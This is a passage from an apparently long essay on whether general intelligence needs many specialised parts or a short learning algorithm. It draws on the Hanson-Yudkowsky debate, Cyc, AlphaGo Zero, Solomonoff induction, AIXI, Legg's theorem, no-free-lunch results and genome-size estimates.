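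They accept that people can improvise, but think this ability is hard to build. Evolution may have achieved it, they think, by combining many specialized programs and adding machinery that tracks the contexts in which each piece of information holds. For example, this machinery would separate a friend's false belief about where the keys are from the knowledge of where they really are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist later known for warning about sudden takeoff, once held a version of this view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he drew on Tooby and Cosmides and called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain the mind the way a few equations explain the motion of the planets. He compared the mind's parts to organs, and thought that a mind without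 one of its main subsystems would fail as completely as a person without a heart.

Yudkowsky conceded in the same paper that engineers could train a neural network on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution, given enough computing power, but he didn't think this amounted to general intelligence. His emphasis had changed by September 2021, when he said in the chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computation.

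### Built in, or learned?

The central argument for many parts starts from the observation that different problems need different solutions. A mind that solves all of them must therefore contain different procedures. But evolution didn't necessarily put those procedures there, because a single learner might have acquired them.

Reading is a clear case of learning producing a specialized part of the brain. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds specially to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection could not have produced a mechanism for it. This fits Minsky's claim that each person develops further methods on top of those the species evolved. His society of mind partly describes trained minds, and someone who believes intelligence has a simple core can accept that part of it.

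Image-recognition networks are another example. Engineers used to build them to examine a small window of the picture at a time, because they knew that an object stays the same when it moves. According to the online essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, there is evidence that transformers, which make fewer such assumptions, develop the same structures on their own as they learn from images. Similarly, a single method of learning might be enough for the block-building robot, since Minsky and Papert showed only that no single method they could write by hand was enough.

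Cosmides and Tooby also wrote that no machine could match evolved systems for acquiring grammar, recognising objects or working out what words mean. This was true when their chapter appeared in the early 2000s. Today's language models do all of these well without being given a separate program for each. But they need far more words than a child hears, so children may still have built-in help.

Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle, the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which ones to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Fewer than a quarter usually get it right. But when the rule is about meeting a requirement to get a benefit, and the cards describe people who might be cheating, most participants get it right, although the logic is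 much the same. Cosmides inferred that people have a mechanism specifically for detecting cheats. But the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn rules for reasoning about permission and obligation from everyday experience, which would explain much of the same pattern. The results show that adults reason differently about different subjects, but they don't show where the difference came from.

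The argument for built-in mechanisms is much stronger where a learner would get no useful feedback. A mouse that had to learn by trial and error which pups were his would have to kill some of his own, and even then he would get no sign that he'd made a mistake. Natural selection can find the right behaviour because it compares the descendants of many mice, which no individual mouse can do. So animals probably need built-in goals, fears and triggers of this kind. Cannell, who believes in a universal learner, accepts that the reward machinery is innate. A machine built to prove theorems doesn't need the mouse's timer, and it can get plenty of feedback from proofs.

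One commenter in a 2017 debate about AI made a more careful case for many parts by comparing them to carpentry tools. A toolbox does not have one tool for wardrobes and another for chests of drawers. Each tool does a narrow subtask, and the carpenter combines them. This version is consistent with Byrnes's point that people invented rockets without having evolved to do so, because the mechanisms would be for subtasks that rocketry shares with older activities. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper mentions a possible example, the brain machinery for recognising faces, which may also help people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. But the more jobs a single mechanism can learn to do, the less it differs from a general learner.

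Tooby makes a stronger claim, which he calls the iron law of intelligence. He argues that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm, only growing collections of "idiot savants". To show how hard these are to combine, he describes being stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his fear of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety. The no-free-lunch theorems resemble the iron law, but they hold only for an average over every possible problem. The law describes a trade-off between narrow programs, such as Tooby's fear of falling. It doesn't apply so easily to a program that specialises in learning, because the same program can become intelligent about many things in turn.

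### Knowledge as the bottleneck

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They called this the Knowledge Principle. Their favourite example comes from Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to build to work out the structure of molecules.

Given the formula C20H43N, Dendral started with about 43 million possible ways to connect the atoms. The rules of valence, which say how many bonds each kind of atom can form, cut these to just under 15 million. Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra left about 1.3 million, and first principles of chemistry removed only about 200,000 more. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data then reduced the remaining million to one. It takes about 25 bits to pick one of 43 million possibilities, and the NMR data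 and rules supplied 20 of them. The order exaggerates their share somewhat, since they might have eliminated many of the same candidates if they had come earlier. But the example shows how specialised knowledge can replace an enormous search.

The paper then goes further with its "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, under which intelligent behaviour needs no undiscovered, sophisticated control structure. Reasoning strategies are themselves pieces of knowledge, on this view, and a standard evaluator can apply them. This is close to saying that the algorithm is simple and already known. Lenat and Branwen disagree mainly about where the content comes from.

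Lenat thought people would have to type in much of the knowledge a program needed. The expert systems of the 1980s failed badly outside their specialities. He and Feigenbaum noted that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. To give programs the common sense they lacked, Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. He predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would begin to learn on its own by reading and running experiments. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but the breakthrough never came. Cyc probably didn't fail because it was too small, since Lenat and Feigenbaum had guessed in 1987 that writers can assume their readers know perhaps a few million things.

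The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a different form of the knowledge view. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people owe their success mostly to inherited techniques that many generations have improved, often without understanding them, and much less to individual intelligence. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and gave the explorers cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers had ordinary human brains and learned to gather and grind nardoo, but they didn't know the local preparation method that makes it safe. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and Burke and Wills died.

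Henrich's argument is compatible with a simple learning algorithm, provided the algorithm is good at learning from other people. It implies that a clever learner on its own would be much less capable than a human adult. But an AI that can read has access to much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the need for cultural knowledge would slow the AI down only where that knowledge isn't written down.

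*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* goes further and argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge is impossible. It disputes Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The essay argues that any set of data supports only so much inference, and three pictures of an apple don't even establish that the world has three dimensions. Even when the data contain an answer, extracting it can take an impractical amount of computation, as with finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. Intelligent systems avoid this computation by reusing stored abstractions. Any helpful assumptions built into a learner are also knowledge, and they too had to come from somewhere.

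The essay is right that something has to supply the knowledge, and the upper bound on K(mind) expresses the same point mathematically. Its claim that there is a mathematical limit on how fast a mind can go from nothing to something is less convincing, since its author admits that the minimum number of steps might be quite small. Such a limit would also reveal little about takeoff, because an AI can start from knowledge that people or earlier systems have already worked out, and developers can copy the AI once it has learned.

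### The argument over content and architecture

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then Yudkowsky thought that a better design for a mind could give one project an enormous lead. Hanson thought this unlikely and cited Lenat. Before Cyc, Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take this conclusion seriously.

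Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word inside it with a random symbol. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well afterwards, but he thought Cyc would have little left beyond some counting and logic. Hanson answered that nobody could hold a conversation either if every word they heard or spoke became a random symbol. Hanson was right that the test is unfair to anything whose job is to talk. Yudkowsky's better argument was that people can't explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Knowing that fact evidently depends on machinery that a list of assertions doesn't supply.

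Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. He also predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. Language models instead learned directly from ordinary writing. A commenter on MinibearRex's later summary of Hanson's post came closer to being right, pointing out that people learn almost everything from a starting program smaller than much existing software. Yudkowsky also came to make this argument, based on the size of the genome. The commenter concluded that if the architectures of the day were already good enough, slow learning was more likely due to a shortage of computing power.

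Lenat and Hanson were right that a capable system needs a vast amount of content, which language models get from trillions of words of text. But Yudkowsky was right that typing in facts would not produce a mind. Neither side expected one fairly simple learner to absorb the content from ordinary text, as language models have.

### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from games between human experts, and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, and its designers gave it the rules but no human games. It started by playing almost at random against itself. Before each move, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which produced better moves than the network made alone. DeepMind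 then trained the network to imitate those moves and predict the winner, and repeated the process. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Players had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program had become stronger by discarding all of it. One laboratory had done this with a simpler design than before, without the market in specialised components that Hanson expected AI to need. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress. He also accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go, unlike most of life,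 lets a program practise against itself.

Hanson thought a single program like AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. To do most things in an economy, programmers combine simple tools in complicated ways, and they spend most of their effort managing the complications. He compared the program to a large terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are getting worse. Every quiet day is evidence that they aren't, so the whole record may show no trend. He thought the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems would be better evidence. He also estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long.

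The definition of Kolmogorov complexity gives another reason for caution about AlphaGo Zero. The program generated its own training data, so if its random choices came from a pseudorandom generator, someone could in principle reproduce every weight in the finished network from the code, the rules of Go and a short starting number. The trained player is therefore algorithmically and informationally simple, even though it has millions of weights. The same can't be true of a mind that knows how to prepare nardoo, because no short set of rules generates that fact. AlphaGo Zero shows that a simple learner can do without human knowledge when it has a perfect simulator, but most of what Lenat calls common sense is about the real world, which nobody can simulate perfectly.

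Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, saying that a defender of Hanson's view could now claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn. He thought this assumption was dangerous to rely on, since people manage to learn such facts from one another.

One commenter on Hanson's reply, who leaned towards Hanson, said two things would move him towards the view that intelligence has a simple core: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the brain is simple and homogeneous, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Neuroscientists have reached no such consensus, but by December 2026 the record of language models largely meets the second condition, since they have gone from clumsy prose to research mathematics on much the same basic design. Another commenter said he would doubt a sudden takeoff if researchers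 worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture and saw no large improvement. That test remains open, because today's AI systems mostly improve their successors by writing code and running experiments, as human researchers do.

### A large toolbox with a simple search

Hanson's view of the mind falls between the many-parts view and the simple core. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make a new city suddenly far better than the rest, because a city's success depends on getting many details right. He expected the same of minds, whose parts depend on one another in ways no designer fully understands. But an engineer who trains a network doesn't have to understand or manage those details, because the training procedure adjusts them all together.

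In a later essay, Hanson suggested how evolution might have produced a brain that is general without a master algorithm. Many single-celled organisms make far more enzymes than they need in any one environment. This surplus helps them survive in varied conditions and lets evolution find new chemical pathways by recombining existing enzymes. Hanson also cites a toy model of logic circuits, in which blind search finds new functions easily with sixteen gates but not with four, because the smaller circuits leave too little room for harmless changes. By analogy, the brain might contain an extra-large set of carefully made mental tools and some simple, general ways of searching for useful combinations. Evolution would do some of this searching, individuals would do more while learning, and culture would do the rest once people could copy one another reliably.

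On this view the search procedure could be short, but the learning algorithm as a whole would be long because it includes the tools. Hanson expects AI to improve fairly steadily as engineers collect more tools, with occasional jumps when someone finds an unusually powerful one or a collection becomes large enough to do an important job. He supports this view by observing that people use less of the brain as they master a task and often recover abilities after brain damage by using other parts. A single general learner with spare capacity would probably show both patterns too, so they don't favour the toolbox view.

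Chollet's lab is trying to build something similar, except that its system is supposed to discover new tools for itself. If that works, the tools will be part of the trained mind, and the program engineers write could still be short. Hanson's view requires at least some important tools that a learner couldn't find on its own in a reasonable time.

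## What mathematics shows about short general learners

The toolbox view and the simple core view differ on how much a short learner could work out for itself. Mathematicians have studied an idealised version of this question since the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff described a prediction method that can be written in a few lines and can learn any pattern a computer can produce. No computer can run this method, and later researchers have studied how much of its predictive power a program can keep if it has to finish its calculations.

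### Solomonoff induction

The task is to predict the next bit of a string from the bits so far. Solomonoff's method has four steps.

1. Take a universal computer, U, and consider every program it can run, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Keep each program whose output begins with the bits observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length. One more bit of length halves the weight.
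4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, each with its own weight. The share of the vote for 1 is the probability that the next bit is 1.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) writes the total weight of the programs that fit a string x as

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output begins with x

This is also the chance that U's output would begin with x if someone chose each bit of its program by flipping a coin. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the method keeps every explanation that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, and favours the simpler ones, as William of Occam did.

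Suppose the string so far is 010101, and pretend that only four programs fit it. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 | 32/32,768 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 0s | 14 | 2/32,768 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 14 | 2/32,768 | 1 |
| Repeat 0101011 forever | 15 | 1/32,768 | 1 |

The programs that predict 0 hold 34 of the 37 units of weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 92 percent. If a 0 arrives, the last two programs drop out, and the method gives 1 a probability of 32/34, or 94 percent, for the next bit. If that 1 arrives too, only the first program is left. The method learns by eliminating programs that the data contradict, without changing the weights of the others.

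It also learns quickly, and the proof is short when the data contain no randomness. Suppose a program of K bits generates the data, and count a mistake whenever at least half the vote goes to the wrong bit. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2^(−K), because the true program always keeps its weight. So the method makes at most K mistakes, however long the string is. For a ten-bit program such as "repeat 01 forever", it makes at most ten.

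For data with some randomness, let μ be the true source, a computable rule that gives the correct probability for each bit. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* limits the total expected squared error of the predictions to roughly K(μ) ln 2. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 700 over an infinite string. The predicted probability could therefore be wrong by ten percentage points or more about 70,000 times on average, and the rest of the time it would be closer. According to *The New AI*, Marcus Hutter showed that the method makes essentially no more errors than any other predictor, even one that knows the true source. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that changing the reference computer changes the error bound only by a constant.

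The bound grows with how much there is to learn. Even this ideal learner could make millions of mistakes on a telephone directory with 23 million bits of numbers, because earlier entries don't help it predict later ones. A short learner can be perfectly general and still need a great deal of data, so Lenat's point about knowledge holds even for the best learner anyone has defined.

The problem is in step 2. Some programs run for a very long time before they print their next bit, others never print it, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell the two kinds apart. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of P(x) would rise towards the true value, but we could never tell how far off it still was.

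### AIXI

Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, takes an action a at each step and receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the final step, it chooses

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m} 2^(−|q|)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's vote, except that each program q is a possible world that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. To its left, the sums average over everything the world might do next, and each "max" picks the best action in response. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

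This can be written in one line of mathematics, but it is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's prediction. The planning alone is infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, planning twenty steps ahead involves 10^40 branches.

Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, so choosing one action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. A forty-character line of code is 320 bits, and 2^320 is about 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short program can therefore be a very general learner and computable, but this one would need too much computation to be practical.

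The choice of reference computer also matters much more for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it recovers from a bad choice of computer, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If most of the initial weight goes to worlds where any change of routine is permanently punished, the agent may never make the change that would show it isn't in one of them. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that claims about AIXI's optimality are "entirely subjective", as Michael Timothy Bennett recounts in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024).

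### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded that no other short method could do the same job and also be computable.

Legg's predictor is a program that reads the first n bits of an infinite sequence and always halts with a guess about the next one. It can *learn to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. He allows it unlimited time, memory and data. Let C_n be the set of all computable sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits, and P_n the set of predictors that can learn every sequence in C_n. The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every n,

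if p is in P_n, then K(p) > n − c

So a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a computable sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the previous bits. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn everything in C_n, this sequence can't be in C_n, so its complexity is more than n. Therefore K(p) + c is more than n, which is the theorem. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can compute which bit p is less likely to predict and output that one.

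A learner that fits in a hundred lines of Python must therefore fail on some sequence that a slightly longer program could generate, so no short, computable predictor is fully universal. Whether this matters for human intelligence depends on what kinds of sequences such learners fail on.

Legg found that sequences which only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. He described one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those that don't match the data, and predicts the next bit using the first remaining program in a fixed order. Eventually it settles on a correct program. The predictor would still be short if 2^n were replaced with 2^(2^n).

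But after only 100 bits, the learner would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next guess. A computer that did a billion billion steps a second would take more than 10^25 times the age of the universe to finish them.

A practical learner has to be fast as well as short, and a weaker form of the difficulty still applies to such learners. Generating the sequence that p fails to predict takes little longer than running p, so for every short, fast learner there are short, fast programs that generate sequences it can't predict. But the generator that Legg constructs runs a copy of the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction, which planets, diseases and grammars don't do. Good encryption also quickly produces sequences that nobody knows how to predict without the key, but people can't predict them either. Legg's proofs are therefore compatible with the claim that a short program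 could learn as well as people do.

Legg also showed that, for n above roughly 1,000 bits, no given formal system can prove that any particular predictor belongs to P_n, although such predictors exist. He therefore expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental. Engineers who only want a learner suited to the real world don't need such a proof, but they have still worked largely by experiment.

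### Putting a price on running time

Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds a penalty for running time, is known as Kt:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) outputs x within t steps }

Suppose three programs produce the same output.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 2^80 | 1,080 |
| B | 1,050 | 2^20 | 1,070 |
| C | 1,100 | 2^20 | 1,120 |

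A ranks first by ordinary Kolmogorov complexity because it is the shortest. B ranks first by Levin's measure because its extra 50 bits of length reduce the time term by 60 bits. C ranks last, even though it is just as fast as B. At a billion billion steps a second, A would take two weeks, while B and C would each take about a trillionth of a second. An engineer who had all three programs would choose C over A.

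The ranking makes sense as a measure of search time. Levin also devised a universal search procedure. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes it as dividing running time among all candidate programs according to their prior probability. A program of length |p| gets about 2^(−|p|) of the time. If it needs t steps, it finishes after the whole search has run for about 2^|p| × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. The procedure would reach B about a thousand times sooner than A.

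So Kt is a poor guide to how much compute a program needs once somebody has it. The thousandfold reduction in compute that Byrnes expects determines whether a gaming card is enough, but it lowers Kt by only ten bits, little more than one character of code.

### No free lunch, and why real data are different

David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem in 1996 showing that every learner scores 50 percent on examples it hasn't seen, on average over all possible problems with two answers. The no-free-lunch theorems appear to rule out even a modest general learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people often cite them to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed method, which is close to the many-parts view.

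A case with one unseen example shows why. Suppose a learner knows the label, 0 or 1, of every object in a collection except the last. The possible labellings of the whole collection come in pairs that differ only in the last label. Any rule for guessing that label is right for exactly one labelling in each pair, so it is right for half of all possible labellings.

Goldblum and colleagues proved a version that shows what this average consists of. Give n objects random labels from C classes. With high probability, every classifier p, however someone found it, needs at least

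log₂ C − (K(p) + smaller terms) / n

bits per label to encode the answers. Guessing at random costs log₂ C bits, so a classifier can beat chance only by as much as its own length allows, which amounts to memorising answers. For a million random two-way labels, a classifier of 10,000 bits can save only about 1 percent.

Nearly all possible datasets are random in this sense, as the counting argument for short programs implies, but the datasets people care about are not. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. If a network gives high probabilities to the correct labels, the network plus a list of corrections takes up less space than the labels. This method compressed the labels for standard sets of small photographs and for most of the tables they tried, so those labels can't plausibly be random.

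They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned from these images even though the tables had no spatial structure, and the team proved that much of this performance would carry over to new data. GPT-3 gave far higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions than to complicated ones. Even untrained language models, whose weights were random, gave higher probabilities to simple continuations.

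This supports a single learner with a general preference for simplicity, rather than a separate design for each subject. The evidence has one bias, because researchers build datasets around questions they expect to have learnable answers. But people can't learn random labels either, so to match them a machine only needs to do well where there is structure to find. The theorems don't establish how much more specific than "the world is compressible" a learner's assumptions have to be. That assumption is short, but it may not be enough to learn a language from as few words as a child hears.

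### Is it simplicity that does the work?

Solomonoff, Hutter, and Goldblum's team all link simplicity to successful generalisation. Bennett thinks the link is a side effect, because simplicity depends on how someone writes a rule down, while generalisation depends on what the rule allows and forbids.

He proposes preferring "weak" rules. The weakness of a rule is the number of complete descriptions of the world that are compatible with it, so a weak rule forbids little. Suppose someone learns a route by following a guide who happens to keep to the left half of a path. "Stay on the path" and "stay on the left half of the path" both fit what the guide did, but the first is weaker and will still work when something blocks the left side. This better rule is also shorter in English, but it would be longer in a language that had a short word for the left half of a path and needed a whole phrase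 for the path itself.

In earlier work, Bennett proved that choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples gives the best chance of generalising, if all tasks are equally likely. In his experiments, this beat choosing the simplest rule by 110 to 500 percent. His 2024 paper adds two propositions. The first is that if the vocabulary has a symbol for every possible fact, any rule takes just one symbol, so all rules are equally simple and simplicity can't predict anything. The second is that a finite vocabulary can be chosen to make weak rules short, in which case simplicity correlates with generalisation without causing it. Bennett thinks engineers and natural selection both favour such vocabularies because they are versatile.

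The first proposition depends on counting symbols instead of bits. Identifying one symbol in a vocabulary of 2^N takes N bits, so measured in bits the rules are all equally long rather than all short. His proof about weakness also assumes that every task is equally likely, but Goldblum's team found that real tasks are far from an even sample. His main point still holds despite both objections, because a rule's length does depend on the vocabulary, and nothing guarantees that the shortest rule is the one that generalises.

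If Bennett is right, the success of Chollet's search for short programs will depend mostly on whether its library of building blocks makes the useful programs short. Bennett's argument also implies that a learning algorithm doesn't generalise well just because it is short, although its length does affect how much there is to find and write down.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Another objection is that learning would take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input's size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argued that learning to behave like a human is intractable, and that anything engineers build in the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy".

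"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people do in them. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

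The proof links her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies sample questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that either a short, efficient program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, on standard assumptions. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

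Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. The original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

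Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions elsewhere. Every step still applies if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Recognising those images would then be intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no learner starts with assumptions well suited to it. Guerzhoy considers one possible repair, based on people's ability to carry out algorithms that are hard to infer from their results, such as encrypting a message by hand. But the algorithm may be easy to learn if the data include its code or the intermediate steps. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it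 is tractable.

His reply succeeds, and there is another gap that he doesn't discuss. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as situations get larger, but it doesn't determine how much is needed at any particular size. Children learn to behave like people within about twenty years, so the situations people face can't be too large for every learner.

Van Rooij and colleagues also try to show that machines can't reproduce human behaviour, which is different from matching human ability. A program can prove theorems without otherwise resembling a mathematician. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that artificial general intelligence itself is mathematically impossible, because no model we can build captures complex systems such as people. But a machine could equal human abilities without being a model of a human.

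### Do hard problems limit what AI can achieve?

Some sceptics accept that human-level AI is possible but think computational complexity will stop it from going much further. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then build one only 1.41 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as those humans. The new AI would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that built it, so there would be no runaway improvement.

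Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the model must leave something out, because an AI could get to 100 percent just by copying itself. He also replies more broadly to the argument that most important problems are intractable, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. On this argument, the agent gains only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on every step, and he thinks each is doubtful or false.

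Most proofs of intractability concern exact answers in the worst case. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats as impractical for a few hundred cities. Trying every route is impractical at that size, but better methods have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length, a difference that would rarely matter to someone planning deliveries.

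Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. Two agents may face the same steep growth in computing time as problems get larger, while one runs a thousand times faster or has a million times as much hardware. Both would eventually meet problems too large to solve, but the agent with more speed or hardware could solve larger ones before reaching that limit. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect shortcuts than the ones evolution gave us, not the ability to solve every hard problem.

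Small advantages can also matter a lot. At his peak, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen was rated about 2882, and the program Komodo reached 3358 in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is about 0.94 points per game. If we treat that as a 94 percent chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Branwen suspects that each additional neuron helped less than the one before, but the total effect was enormous.

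Branwen's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory sets a low limit on AI. It doesn't show that progress above human level will be fast, because returns could still diminish quickly for reasons unrelated to complexity classes. Branwen accepts that computation might limit AI, but he thinks finding out where would require measuring how much an AI improves with more data and computation, how much that improves its performance on real tasks, and what it gains from performing better.

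## How much of the brain's design the genome can hold

Mathematics doesn't rule out a short program that learns as well as people do, but it doesn't tell us how to write one. The human genome is a biological recipe for such a learner, and we can measure its length. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits. That gives a maximum of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, an article on how far people's brains share a common layout, notes that this is roughly what an old compact disc holds.

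Each person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which differ at only about one base in a thousand. Once the first copy is known, the second takes only about 5 megabytes to describe, so people who double the figure to include both copies overstate the total.

### From 775 megabytes to the brain's share

Roughly half of the genome consists of repeated sequences, but it compresses poorly because mutations have changed the copies since they arose. The best compression programs for DNA need about 1.6 bits per base, or 620 megabytes in all. If the differences between copies don't matter, we can drop the repeats, which leaves about 390 megabytes.

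Biologists disagree much more about how much of the genome is functional. Commenters on the online essay *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* cite two common estimates. The ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, found biochemical activity in about 80.4 percent of it. The other estimate, about 8.2 percent, counts only DNA that has changed so slowly in mammals that natural selection must have been removing mutations from it.

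The lower figure, 8.2 percent, is the better guide to how much information the genome holds, because cells also copy and bind DNA that has no use. Each child has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent had. If the exact letters mattered in 80.4 percent of the genome, about 56 of those mutations would fall where they could do harm, and selection could hardly remove them fast enough. At 8.2 percent, only about six would fall there. The lower figure may still leave out some useful DNA. A commenter on a 2012 neuroscience essay described a stretch of DNA that had changed almost freely since the ancestors of humans and zebrafish split, although the human version still kept zebrafish embryos alive.

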